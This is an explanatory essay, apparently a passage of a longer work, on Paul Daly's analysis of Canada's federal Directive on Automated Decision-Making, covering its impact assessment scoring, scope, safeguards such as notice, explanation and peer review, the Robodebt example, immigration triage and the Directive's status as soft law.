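# Paul Daly's analysis of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making

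## Daly's project and what the Directive requires

The Directive on Automated Decision-Making is the Canadian federal government's internal rulebook for software that makes decisions about people or helps officials make them. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets management rules for federal departments, issued the Directive, which took effect in April 2019. Paul Daly, a professor of administrative law at the University of Ottawa, considers it a helpful framework but thinks it cannot by itself ensure that decisions are lawful or just, because its coverage and safeguards have gaps and it is not binding.

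Daly posted *Accountable Automated Decision-making* on his blog, Administrative Law Matters, in May 2023. The post comes from a longer article in which he compares three ways of holding officials to account for their use of technology: legislation, soft law (policies and guidance that steer conduct without binding force) and judicial review, where a court examines whether a decision was lawful, reasonable and fairly made. He finds serious limits in all three. The Directive is his main example of soft law.

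Some of Daly's criticism comes from the law professor Teresa Scassa. He cites her 2021 article on the Directive for his general verdict, and cites her again for some of his specific objections, including the one about automation bias, the tendency of people to defer to a machine's output.

### Artificial administration

Daly uses the term "artificial administration" for the replacement or displacement of human officials' decisions by information technology. Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council agreed to fund his research on it, and he published the project description as *Artificial Administration* on Administrative Law Matters. Its central question is when officials may properly rely on machines to make, or help make, decisions that affect Canadians. Daly had in mind existing practice at the Canada Revenue Agency, which was using predictive analytics on tax debts, and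 at Employment and Social Development Canada, which was scoring files for risk to find overpayments. Press reports also described an immigration system, then in development, that would learn from thousands of past applications and recommend whether to accept new ones.

In *Artificial Administration*, a paper he posted in November 2019, Daly accepts that information technology can make administration more accurate and efficient, and he tries to identify when its use is appropriate. He worries most about opacity. Technologists are often content with a correlation that predicts well, while lawyers want to know why a decision came out as it did.

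In his project description, Daly draws on earlier writers on algorithms to identify three causes of that opacity. Companies protect their code as a trade secret, few people can read code, and a machine-learning system may rely on patterns across millions of examples that nobody can put into words. A government can address the first through its contracts and the second by hiring people who can read code. The third is harder to address because it leaves officials unable to give reasons for a decision.

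### Two yardsticks

Daly tests both the technology and the rules for it against two standards. The first is administrative law, the court-enforced rules on how public bodies may use their powers. These rules require officials to stay within the authority a statute gives them, and often to give the affected person adequate reasons.

Some of the older doctrines are hard to apply to software. An official with discretion may adopt detailed guidelines to treat like cases alike, but must typically still listen to someone who asks for an exception. That duty complicates using software to apply guidelines to thousands of files, a task that otherwise seems ideal for it. Daly infers that the applicant must be able to understand the technology. He also infers a demanding requirement for front-line officers, who must understand it themselves and have the expertise and authority to modify it if necessary.

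The second standard, administrative justice, is wider. It takes in how public bodies treat people, whether their decisions are correct, whether their procedures are fair and what chance people have to challenge the result. A decision can be lawful and still do badly on this measure. To say what doing well would look like, Daly borrows three models from *Bureaucratic Justice*, Jerry Mashaw's 1983 book on disability benefit claims in the United States:

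- **Bureaucratic rationality.** Officials gather the relevant information and decide on the basis of it, generally at low cost.
- **Professional treatment.** Doctors, social workers or other professionals dominate, and the norms of their profession govern what information they collect and how they apply the law to it.
- **Moral judgment.** An independent and impartial decision-maker adjudicates, much as a judge would.

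The same disability claim could be decided by a clerk checking the file against criteria, a doctor assessing the claimant, or a tribunal hearing both sides. Daly argues that automation tends to push decisions towards the first model, because a program fixes in advance what can happen to a file. Some decisions lose nothing by this, but others lose the judgment that made the process acceptable. He later puts Robodebt, Australia's automated pursuit of supposed benefit overpayments, in the second group.

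When the Directive was new, Daly called it and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation "skeletal", leaving legislation and judicial decisions to fill in the detail. Since then, the Treasury Board's own officials have added most of the detail through successive amendments.

### The successive texts

- **April 2019.** The Directive took effect on 1 April, after a 2018 draft. Departments had until 1 April 2020 to comply, and the rules covered systems that they developed or procured after that second date.
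- **March 2021.** The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the department that drafts and reviews the Directive, published an amended text on 29 March. At this stage the Directive was due for review every six months.
- **April 2022.** Consultation on the third review began, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Troisième examen de la Directive sur la prise de décisions automatisée* (2022).
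- **25 April 2023.** The amendments from the third review came into force. In the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023), the chief information officer gave new systems until 25 October 2023 to comply and existing ones until 25 April 2024. Reviews moved to a two-year cycle.
- **November 2024.** The Secretariat circulated a draft for the fourth review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). Consultation ran to 8 January 2025, with publication planned for late spring, as the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* page records.
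- **June 2025.** The revised text appeared. Button, a company that sells digital services to governments, gives 24 June 2026 as the compliance deadline for systems that predate 24 June 2025.

The last entry is less well supported than the others. IAB Canada's *Policy Summer Reading List*, from an advertising trade body, also reports the update, but only Button gives the deadline. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* carries a revision date of 24 June 2025 but mentions only the old cut-off of April 2020. There is better official evidence for the revision itself, because the Secretariat's current guidance places the peer review duty at subsection 6.3.7, while the 2023 text had it at 6.3.5 and the draft at 6.3.6.

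Daly published his post about three weeks after the April 2023 amendments, but it describes the text they replaced. He writes that the Directive applies only to "external services", a limit the amendments had just removed, and his quotation on explanations does not match the 2023 wording. Some of his criticisms were therefore out of date when he posted them, but others still applied after both rounds of amendment.

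### From questionnaire to impact level

The Directive's basic mechanism has stayed the same throughout. Before using an automated decision system (any technology that makes an administrative decision or supports the person who makes it), a department fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers produce a score, which gives an impact level from I to IV, and the level determines how strict the safeguards must be. The department completes the questionnaire itself, once at the start of the design phase and again before launch to check that the answers fit the system it built. It then publishes the final result on the government's open data portal.

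Daly counted 48 questions about risk and 33 about mitigation in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. By May 2024 the tool had 51 and 34, and the current version of its page, dated 28 May 2026, lists 65 and 41.

The risk questions carry up to 169 points. Data accounts for 55 (for instance, whether the system uses personal information and how sensitive it is) and the likely impact on people for 52. The rest are for the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8, from a single question). Departments that do not know an answer are instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option, which lowers the score on risk questions.

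A department can earn up to 77 points on the mitigation questions, for consulting people inside and outside government and for measures on data quality, privacy and procedural fairness (the duty to let an affected person know the case and respond to it before an impartial decision-maker). If it earns at least 80% of those points, which means 62 or more, its raw risk score is reduced by 15%. Otherwise it gets no reduction.

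The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, falls into one of four brackets:

| Impact level | Score | Expected impact | Typical duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none | Reversible and brief |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate | Likely reversible, short-term |
| III | 51–75% | High | Difficult to reverse, ongoing |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual |

A system with a raw score of 95, for example, has 56% of the 169 possible points, which puts it in Level III. The discount lowers its score to 80.75, or 48%, which puts it in Level II. The discount can never move a system by more than one level, and it changes the level only of systems in the lower part of a bracket. But a move from Level III to Level II is important because the Directive requires a human to make the final decision starting at Level III.

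Once the level is set, only a new assessment with updated information can lower it. Carrying out the safeguards required at that level does not. Departments must also revisit the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

### The duties at each level

Some duties in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* apply at every impact level. The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme (a senior civil servant) must ensure that the department develops processes to test the data and the model for unintended bias before launch and to monitor outcomes afterwards. The department must consult its lawyers from the concept stage, tell clients how they can challenge a decision, and publish information on how well the system works. When the department buys proprietary software, the government must keep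 the right to access and test it for an audit, investigation or court case. This partly addresses the opacity that Daly attributes to trade secrets.

The other duties increase with the impact level. Daly listed seven, and the April 2023 amendments added Gender-based Analysis Plus, a study of how a project affects different groups of people. The table compares the 2023 duties with those in the November 2024 draft. The draft shows the direction of the 2025 revision, but not necessarily its final wording.

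| Duty | April 2023 text | November 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | I: none. II–III: at least one expert. IV: at least two. | Same numbers. |
| Notice | I: none. II: plain-language notice in every service channel. III–IV: also published documentation on the system. | I–II: plain-language notice. III–IV: notice that also directs clients to the published explanation. |
| Human involvement | I–II: none required. III–IV: specific points of human intervention, and a human makes the final decision. | I–II: none required in each decision, but people check quality and can override the system. III–IV: humans review the output, and a human makes the final decision. |
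| Explanation | Lower levels: general explanation published. Higher levels: explanation to the client with any refusal or regulatory action. | I: general explanation published. II–IV: also an individual explanation with any refusal or regulatory action. |
| Training | I: none. II: documentation. III: also courses. IV: recurring courses, with a check on completion. | I–II: general training for each role. III–IV: recurring training that covers technical aspects. |
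| Contingency planning | I–II: none. III–IV: recovery and continuity plans. | No separate duty. |
| Approval | I–II: none. III: deputy head. IV: Treasury Board. | I–II: assistant deputy minister. III: deputy head. IV: Treasury Board. |
| Gender-based Analysis Plus | I: none. II–IV: required. | Same levels. |

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's current *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* confirms the numbers of experts in the table. It also still lists contingency plans for Levels III and IV among the documents that a department should give its reviewers, so the contingency planning duty that the draft left out may well have survived. Button reports that deputy ministers must personally authorise Level II systems as well as Level III ones. That matches neither the 2023 text nor the draft, and the draft is the better guide on approvals.

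Peer review is also the outside check on the department's own scoring, so it matters more to the scheme than its one row suggests. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat says reviewers should first validate the questionnaire answers and confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies, they should stop until the department has dealt with them. They then look at data quality, fairness, privacy, security and the model itself. The department may reject their recommendations if it gives a rationale. Both the report and the department's response go to the assistant deputy minister before launch, and the department publishes the review or a plain-language summary. Peer review is required only from Level II up, so a system that a department has scored at Level I goes into service without a reviewer checking the score.

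## Which systems are covered and how their impact is graded

In his May 2023 post on Administrative Law Matters, Daly objects that the Directive covers only new systems, only the federal government and only "external services". The Treasury Board had already removed the "external services" limit by the time he posted. Its officials have since softened the restriction to new systems, but the Board has no power to extend the Directive beyond the federal government.

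### Daly's objections on scope

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2021 text limited the Directive to external services, meaning those with clients outside government, such as employment insurance and passports. A department could therefore use software to choose its own staff without following the rules. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, who worked on AI policy at the Secretariat, called this a key problem in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*. They cited a recent campaign to diversify the senior ranks of the public service, which, according to press reports, had used automated systems to shortlist candidates from behavioural assessments. They also cited Amazon's experimental hiring system, which learned from ten years of mostly male résumés and came to favour men.

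In the Government of Canada's notice of the April 2023 amendments, the chief information officer gave hiring, performance management and security screening as examples of what the Directive would now cover. The scope guide dated June 2025 confirms that federal employees count as clients and lists résumé screening among the covered uses, so this objection no longer applies.

The same amendments fixed a problem that Daly does not mention. The 2021 text applied to systems used to "recommend or make" a decision, and some readers concluded that it excluded software with a smaller role. Bitar and colleagues explained that the directive was meant to cover any system that could influence a decision, even one that only recognises text in a client's documents. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text therefore refers to making a decision "or a related assessment", which covers software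 that only summarises a file for the officer who decides on eligibility.

Daly's point about new systems is still partly right. The 2021 and 2023 texts and the November 2024 draft all keep the April 2020 cut-off. But under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's scope guide, an older system counts as new once a department significantly modifies it. Significant modifications include upgrading its analytical capabilities, using it on a different group of clients, or giving it to another department. Security patches, a move to cloud hosting and minor retraining don't count, so a department can keep an old system running without following the Directive.

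The Directive still applies only to federal bodies. The Treasury Board issues it under the Financial Administration Act, a federal statute, and it covers departments as that Act defines them. No amendment could extend it to provincial decisions, such as those about social assistance.

### What remains outside

The Directive applies to about 97 federal institutions, but not to the Canada Revenue Agency, whose own statute exempts it. This is a serious gap for Daly's purposes, since the agency's predictive analytics on tax debts helped prompt his research. Invest in Canada Hub is exempt for a similar reason. The Canadian Armed Forces are not covered because they are not a "department" under the Act, although National Defence is one.

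The 2021 and 2023 texts also exclude Agents of Parliament, which are independent offices such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2024 draft deletes the list of these offices but does not state that they now fall within the Directive. It encourages any body outside the rules to follow them as good practice.

National security systems also remain outside the Directive. The 2021 text excluded them expressly. The 2023 text does not mention them, but its parent policy, the Policy on Service and Digital, still excludes them. In its guide, the Secretariat asks departments to comply as far as they can without harming national security, for example by meeting every requirement except certain disclosures.

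The widest exclusion depends on what a department uses a system for. The Directive covers only administrative decisions, meaning those that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It excludes research, programme evaluation, drafting and spam filtering. It also excludes systems under test, but it covers pilots that contribute to decisions about real clients.

It is harder to distinguish software that replaces a person's judgment from software that applies a rule requiring none. The directive doesn't cover software that rejects applicants under 18 because the regulations set that age, but it does cover software that sorts applications by complexity using criteria it generated itself. The department makes this distinction with advice from its lawyers.

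### Daly's map of federal uses

How much these limits matter depends on how departments use the technology. In *Mapping Artificial Intelligence Use in the Government of Canada*, Daly (2023) studied this use through the impact assessments that departments had published under the Directive and through searches of departmental websites in 2021. He included only systems that deal with the public, partly because they are easier to identify, and sorted them into seven kinds.

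| Use | Example |
|---|---|
| Making public resources more accessible | A website that routes access-to-information requests to more than 240 institutions |
| Modelling natural and human activity | Mapping crop types from satellite images |
| Assessing performance | Fatigue scores for aviation work schedules |
| Directing enforcement resources | Detecting fraud patterns in immigration applications |
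| Advising on eligibility | Quaid, an immigration chatbot that had sent over 70,000 automated replies |
| Triaging applications | Express Entry, which scores and ranks would-be permanent residents |
| Making or assisting eligibility decisions | Approving the eligibility of straightforward visa applicants |

Daly's main finding was that technology "rarely, if ever" displaced human decision-making. Most of it was used well before any decision about a person. Even the immigration systems, the most sophisticated he found, could approve eligibility but not refuse it. "Rarely, if ever" is a slight overstatement, since an automatic approval of eligibility settles part of the case without a human.

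Daly presented the map as partial, and it was based on little evidence. Bitar and colleagues counted only five published assessments when they wrote their review, and thought many institutions might not have known about the Directive. Systems outside the Directive's scope had no assessments to publish, so Daly could find them only if a department had described them online.

Daly worries little about the first three uses. A crop map does not interfere with anybody's rights, and the fatigue software informs work schedules for groups of employees. Enforcement worries him more, even though anyone the software singles out will still get a chance to respond before a sanction is imposed. If facial recognition directs attention to a particular group, its members face more investigations than other people, whatever the outcome. Bad advice on eligibility can also do harm before any decision, by discouraging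 people from applying.

In triage and eligibility decisions, Daly is concerned about the cases that the machine does not approve. Officers may give these closer scrutiny, and the sorting may reflect old prejudices. For instance, a model trained on past approvals of sponsored spouses is likely to favour couples who had a conventional courtship and wedding. Daly accepts that officers have the same biases, and leaves open whether the gain in efficiency justifies entrenching them in software.

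Daly thinks some automated decisions are riskier than others. Simple rules worry him little because people can know and revise them. He thinks some discretionary decisions, such as radio spectrum auctions, may even benefit from more predictability. He calls for the most care with decisions that fall between these two kinds, where an official has to judge a person's circumstances.

### Federal use since the study

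Daly's finding is now out of date. For some time afterwards, the government itself had no "full and complete list" of federal AI uses, according to Kara Beckles, a Treasury Board official quoted by Global News. The first public AI Register appeared on 28 November 2025. It lists more than 400 systems from 42 institutions, some in full use and others in early research, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). The Register leaves out AI embedded in low-risk commercial products such as spell checkers. The Secretariat notes that federal AI systems date back to 1994, so the Directive's 2020 cut-off could matter in practice.

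The Register is less informative than the government had promised. The Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* included a milestone for a register with information on how each model was trained and how departments dealt with bias, among other things. To meet the milestone, the government needed only a "minimum viable product" built from existing data, and it marked the milestone complete in December 2025.

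Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries in the Register and found that 86% of the systems were deployed internally, for efficiency. This does not confirm Daly's picture of technology that stays away from decisions about the public, because a tool can be internal in the sense that officials use it and still affect those decisions. For example, a tool that officers use to assess benefit claims can affect whether a claimant gets paid. Das and colleagues also found that the Register obscures the discretion officials exercise when they work with these systems. For both reasons, the Register cannot show whether "rarely, if ever" still holds.

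There is reason to expect more automation. Pringle (2026), in *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service*, reported in November that the government would spend $1 billion on adopting AI in departments and services, while the public service remained on pace to shrink by 10% by 2029. With fewer officials to review files, departments will be under more pressure to let automated systems decide them.

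### Grading by impact and the Robodebt example

Daly cites Scassa for the point that the Directive does not generally require a human decision-maker below the higher impact levels. He then objects, without citing anyone, that some decisions call for professional treatment or moral judgment yet may get a low grade because their consequences are reversible. His example is Robodebt, which he thinks "might not have qualified as high-impact".

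In *Artificial Administration in Action*, Daly describes how the Australian scheme worked. Officials at Centrelink, the government's benefits service, had for years compared people's annual income in tax records with the fortnightly income they declared while on benefits. If the figures did not match, staff investigated, for instance by calling the employer. The new programme made recipients explain the discrepancy themselves through an online portal, in some cases with evidence going back to 2010. If they could not, an algorithm spread their annual income evenly over 26 fortnights, treated any gap between that average and their declared income as undeclared earnings, and generated a debt notice.

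The method fails for anyone whose income is uneven. Suppose a casual worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, and earns nothing and claims benefits for the other half. She declares everything correctly. Her average over the year is $1,000 a fortnight, so the algorithm wrongly attributes $1,000 of undeclared income to her for every fortnight she spent on benefits.

Under the new programme, cases generated for enforcement rose from 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week. Many people accepted the averaged figure, perhaps because they trusted it or no longer had the records to dispute it. Daly grants that poor design was partly to blame, but he also thinks officials would have listened to people's circumstances and told them what to do next. Centrelink exempted people it had flagged as vulnerable, but the algorithm could not detect who was close to becoming vulnerable. In Mashaw's terms, bureaucratic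 rationality had replaced professional treatment.

A Canadian version of the scheme would probably fall within the Directive. The Secretariat's guide excludes systems that only automate calculations, but the scheme did more than divide by 26. It also automated the judgment that somebody owed money, which Centrelink staff used to make after checking the facts.

Robodebt's grade is less certain. Under the 2021 and 2023 definitions, the grade depends on the effects on people's rights, health or well-being and economic interests, and on ecosystems. False debts imposed on people who rely on benefits look like a high impact on economic interests, which points to Level III. But a government can cancel a debt and refund the money, which points to Level II. The definitions describe how reversible decisions at each level will "often" be, so a reversible decision can still be Level III. Robodebt's effects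 may also have been hard to reverse for people who had gone without money for months, or who never learned that their debts were wrong.

The questionnaire also measures more than reversibility. In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's current version, a system that received the maximum points on all 20 impact questions and none elsewhere would score 31%, which is Level II. It would need roughly 34 more points from the other areas to reach Level III.

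Robodebt would have picked up some of those points for using personal tax and benefit records and for dealing with vulnerable people. It would have earned few for its algorithm, which was easy to explain and did not learn. Nobody can calculate the exact score without Centrelink's answers. Level I seems implausible because it would have required 42 points or fewer, but Level II and Level III both seem possible. If it answered honestly, Centrelink would have struggled to earn the mitigation discount, since it had not modelled in advance how many debts the system would overstate. But a department that trusted its own averaging would have expected few false debts and might have scored the impact as modest.

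So Daly's cautious "might not" is fair. At Level II under the 2023 text, the system could have issued debts without an official deciding each one, but at least one outside expert would have had to review the system first.

The 2024 draft adds equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy to the interests at stake, and it takes account of who the clients are and how sensitive the data is. These changes would push a scheme like Robodebt towards a higher impact level. But the draft also makes reversibility part of the description of impact. A Level III decision now has "high, difficult to reverse and potentially ongoing" effects, so a decision with serious but reversible effects does not fit neatly into any level.

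Departments have used reversibility to justify low grades. Daly's mapping study includes ArriveCAN, the app that checked travellers' vaccination status during the pandemic. It scored low because an officer could correct any error with a manual check, even though a negative result could in practice stop someone from boarding a plane. Daly does not dispute that grade, because the law, not the app, set the entry rules. The immigration department made a similar argument about visas, saying that people it refuses can reapply at any time.

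Daly's objection applies most strongly to the method of adding up points. The assessments do cover judgment. One, for a system that reads employers' comments on employment records, describes the decisions as needing only "minimal" judgment or discretion. But adding up points makes the need for judgment one risk among many, so low scores elsewhere can outweigh it. A decision that needs a professional who can listen to the person affected, as Daly thinks decisions about benefit debts do, still needs one when the data is harmless and the government can return the money.

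## Notice, explanation, human decision-makers and recourse

The Directive gives the people affected by an automated decision system four main protections: notice that the department uses it, an explanation of the result, a human decision-maker in some cases, and information on how to challenge the decision. In his Administrative Law Matters post, Daly criticises the first three.

The best evidence of the current wording is Mabkhout's *Directive* (2026), a study of directives as legal instruments that cites the June 2025 text clause by clause. The November 2024 draft includes some details that Mabkhout leaves out.

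### Notice

Under the 2025 text, a department must tell people that an automated system makes or assists with the decision. The notice must be prominent, in plain language, and in every channel the department uses to deliver the service. Mabkhout credits the third review with extending notice beyond websites, but the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2021 text already referred to all service channels.

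Daly objects that this focus on notice understates what procedural fairness requires, which is a meaningful opportunity to respond. Suppose a department uses software to flag applications that may contain forged documents. The department could satisfy the notice duty by stating on its website that software helps to assess applications. But if the software flags an applicant's bank statement, fairness would normally require an officer to tell her about the suspicion and let her respond before refusing her application. A general notice cannot do this because it is posted before the suspicion arises.

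Neither round of amendments fixes this. The November 2024 draft widens the notice duty but adds no right to respond. The legal duty of fairness still applies whatever the notice says, and the Directive lists compliance with procedural fairness among its expected results. But a department may wrongly assume that posting the notice is enough.

Mabkhout's related complaint is that the Directive provides no process for public comment. The Secretariat has surveyed stakeholders about proposed amendments, but it did so voluntarily. A comment process would give the public a say in the general rules, though it wouldn't help the applicant whose bank statement was flagged.

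### Explanation

The Directive's general rule is that a department must give clients a meaningful explanation of how and why it made a decision. An appendix narrows this rule, so clients get an individual explanation only when the system is higher-impact and the decision is a refusal or regulatory action.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2024 draft would require more detail in the individual explanation. The department would have to describe the main factors behind the system's output, for example by giving the weight the system assigned to each, and say how officers used that output. If the adopted text kept this wording, a department would struggle to justify refusing people on the basis of a model whose workings nobody can explain.

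Daly objects that people who receive favourable decisions get no individual explanation, even if bias or a legal error affected the decision. A biased approval can harm other people. Suppose a grant programme has a fixed budget and its software favours applicants from large cities. The successful applicants have no reason to complain. Rejected applicants learn why the department refused them, but they can't see that it approved weaker applications from large cities.

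The 2023 text and the 2024 draft both keep the link to refusals, so the amendments do not resolve this objection. But Daly overstates the problem when he writes that the Directive offers no "accountability mechanism" for tainted positive decisions. The duties to test for unintended bias and monitor outcomes cover favourable decisions as well as refusals. According to Mabkhout, the 2025 text also requires departments to check for human rights infringements.

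These checks could reveal the bias towards large cities, but the department carries them out itself. The draft would help outsiders a little by requiring the department to include the results of any reviews or audits in its published general explanation.

### Human involvement and sub-delegation

Mabkhout confirms that the 2025 text still requires a human to make the final decision only at Levels III and IV. Daly takes his objection to this limit from Teresa Scassa's *Administrative Law and the Governance of Automated Decision-Making* (2021). The quality checks and overrides in the 2024 draft partly address this objection, but a Level I or II system could still refuse someone without an official looking at the file.

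In European law, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. That right doesn't depend on a questionnaire score, but Daly points out that it covers only decisions made "solely" by machine and that national law can create exceptions. The Directive is broader in one respect, because it applies even where an officer makes the final decision, as the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat explains in its scope guide.

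Daly also adopts Scassa's point that the Directive does not "anticipate" problems of sub-delegation. Parliament usually gives a power to a particular person, such as a minister or an immigration officer, who cannot pass it to somebody else unless the statute allows it. If software makes the decision instead, a person who is refused could argue that the official has unlawfully handed over the power.

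Parliament has dealt with this problem in immigration. Section 186.1 of the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act allows the minister and officers to use automated systems to make decisions under the Act. The United Kingdom has had a similar provision for social security since 1998. But Daly finds few such laws and doubts that they achieve much. An official who may lawfully use a machine must still comply with the rest of administrative law, and authorizing its use by statute does not improve administrative justice.

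Daly is intrigued by the argument that a decision by a machine may not be a decision at all, though a statute can defeat it. The argument comes from *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, a 2018 case in the Full Federal Court of Australia. A taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that seemed to say he could settle his debt, including the interest, by paying a lump sum. He paid, but the tax office later told him that he still owed interest. The majority, with one judge dissenting, sided with the tax office and held that there had been no decision to waive the interest, because producing the letter had not involved "a mental process of reaching a conclusion".

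*Pintarich* does not bind Canadian courts. If they adopted its reasoning, someone refused by an automated system could argue that nobody had yet decided her case, but someone approved by one could find that the approval had no legal effect, much as the Australian taxpayer did.

No amendment to the Directive could settle the question of sub-delegation, because the Treasury Board cannot give officials a power that a statute withholds. Scassa and Daly are right that the Directive has no rule on sub-delegation, but a department that follows it should at least notice the problem before launch. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat says in its guidance on the Algorithmic Impact Assessment that the mandatory legal consultation can confirm whether a programme has the authority to automate, and the questionnaire includes a question about whether the project needs new legal authority.

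### Automation bias and peer review

Even where the Directive requires a human to make the decision, that person may just accept the system's output. Daly therefore argues, citing Scassa, that requiring human decision-makers more widely would not be enough. Mabkhout, also relying on Scassa, explains that officials defer because they tend to see a system's output as scientific and neutral. She adds that a system which steers officials towards certain outcomes may fetter their discretion, meaning that they treat its recommendation as settled when the law requires them to consider the individual case.

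Mabkhout finds that the 2025 text still lacks guidance on how departments should reduce automation bias, though the 2024 draft includes some measures that could help. At Levels III and IV, people would have to review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness. Departments would also have to record each time a person overrode a system, and use those records to find and correct problems.

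Override records are hard to interpret, though. If officers accept 99% of a system's recommendations, the system may be very good or the officers may have stopped checking. A department could find out by including some recommendations it knew to be wrong and counting how many the officers caught, but the draft doesn't require this.

Daly accepts, again citing Scassa, that the Directive tries to remove bias from the system itself through peer review. Automation bias is a different problem, in which officers rely too heavily on the system. Outside experts reviewing a model before launch can find that it treats one group worse than another, but officers' over-reliance may develop only after months of use.

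The amendments have strengthened peer review somewhat. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text, departments can avoid commissioning a review by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The 2024 draft removes that option and clarifies that the experts review the impact assessment and its supporting documents as well as the system.

The reviewers' independence is a weaker point. In its guide to peer review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat recommends experts from outside the department but does not require them. The department chooses the reviewer and decides whether any conflict of interest is serious. The guide lists payment for the review as a possible conflict but allows it if the amount is fair and the department documents it. The Secretariat expects reviewers to have at least five years of relevant experience, although a department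 may accept a combination of education and experience instead.

The guide also calls for technical and ethical expertise, which one person may not have, yet one reviewer is enough at Levels II and III.

### Recourse

Mabkhout reports that the 2025 text requires departments to provide clients with all available means of challenging an automated decision. The 2024 draft also required those means to be "timely, effective, and easy to access". This standard appears in neither Mabkhout's account nor the Secretariat's May 2026 guidance on the impact assessment, so it may not be in the final text.

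Even with that standard, the duty would mostly direct people to existing remedies, such as an internal review, an appeal or a court application. It does not create a new remedy for automated decisions.

Daly has written little about this part of the Directive. His post concentrates on what judicial review can do and does not discuss the recourse clause. Michael Karanicolas, another critic of the Directive, addressed recourse more directly in 2019, calling for a complaints procedure.

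Such a procedure could deal with problems that an appeal may miss. An appeal is mainly about whether the decision was right, but a person might want to complain that the department never told her it was using software, or that it gave the system too low an impact level. Mabkhout, citing Scassa, likewise finds that the Directive offers people affected by decisions no concrete mechanism of redress.

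The 2024 draft comes closer to what Karanicolas wanted by requiring departments to document complaints from clients and use them to correct problems. But it doesn't specify how a client should complain, who would investigate or whether she would get an answer.

### A spousal sponsorship application

Canada's immigration triage system, which Daly uses as an example, raises most of these problems. Suppose a Canadian sponsors her husband for permanent residence. The system sorts applications by complexity. If it classifies the couple's file as straightforward, it automatically approves their eligibility. Otherwise, an officer reviews the file. Section 186.1 provides the legal basis for the automatic approvals.

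A sponsored spouse qualifies only if the marriage is genuine, so automatic approval under the triage system means that the department has accepted the marriage without an officer assessing it. The system is therefore closer to deciding whether marriages are genuine than Daly suggested in his mapping study, where he wrote that Canada was still a long way from machine-learning tools that do so.

Daly's concern about a bias towards conventional marriages applies here. A marriage that followed a short courtship, or had no family celebration, may be just as genuine but look less like the marriages that officers approved before. The couple's application would be more likely to go to an officer and take longer.

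Daly also fears that officers will scrutinize the remaining files more harshly. He admits that this is difficult to establish and that nothing in the process obviously prompts officers to be suspicious. But over time they may learn what a low-complexity file looks like and notice that they rarely see one. They would then expect a problem in each file.

Suppose, for example, that officers used to handle 1,000 applications and refuse 60 of them, or 6%. The system now approves 400 that officers would have approved anyway. The officers are left with 600 applications, including the same 60 that deserve refusal, so their refusal rate rises to 10% even if their standards stay the same. An officer who gets used to refusing one application in ten may start to doubt couples she would once have believed.

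The Directive's safeguards would do little for a genuine couple in this position. They would get a general notice that the department uses an automated system. If the officer approved them after months of extra questions, they would get no individual explanation and have no refusal to challenge. If she refused them, they would get an explanation and could seek recourse. But the explanation would probably be about their own evidence, and both they and the officer might be unaware that the triage had made her stricter.

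Daly's remedy is blind random sampling. In the example, the department could take 100 of the 400 files the system would have approved and mix them in with the officers' other work, without telling the officers which files these were. The officers would then see more ordinary couples. The samples would also test the officers' standards. The officers should approve all 100 files, so if they refused eight, the department would know they had become stricter.

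The immigration department replies that it keeps officers from seeing the system's rules and checks the system's approvals. Hiding the rules should make it harder for officers to copy the system's reasoning, but an officer who knows that straightforward files go elsewhere can still infer that the system did not approve the ones on her desk. Checking approvals can reveal couples whom the system should not have approved, but not genuine couples whom officers wrongly refuse.

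## The Directive's legal status and what courts can enforce

If an officer wrongly refuses a couple's sponsorship application, the couple can ask the Federal Court to review the refusal. The Directive's legal status determines whether they could also rely on a breach of it. Daly presents that status as perhaps the Directive's most important limit.

### Soft law and internal sanctions

In his May 2023 post on Administrative Law Matters, Daly classes the Directive as soft law, along with operational manuals and training guides. He adds that the Directive provides no sanctions for non-compliance, which he considers a feature of all soft law.

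Daly thinks amendments could fix some of the Directive's faults, but two problems would remain. The Treasury Board can easily revise the Directive but has no binding way to enforce it. The Directive also can't be specific about any one technology or department because the same text covers many of both. For example, the duty to give a "meaningful explanation" has to apply to both visa triage and benefit claims.

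The Directive's lack of enforcement is a stronger objection than its generality. A statute on automated decisions would also have to be general, so generality has little to do with soft law. A department can also write more detailed rules for its own systems.

The government describes its directives as mandatory. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Framework for the Management of Compliance* (2010) counts directives among the Treasury Board's "mandatory requirements", and the Secretariat's scope guide says that systems used in administrative decisions "are required to comply". Section 7 of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text, which was in force when Daly posted, says that the consequences of non-compliance can include any measure the Financial Administration Act allows. It refers readers to the compliance framework, which gives these examples:

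| Severity | For a department | For an official |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Discussions, comments in a management assessment | Training, coaching |
| Moderate | More reporting, internal reorganisation | Reassignment, comments in an appraisal |
| More severe | Conditions on funding | Reprimand, suspension, demotion |
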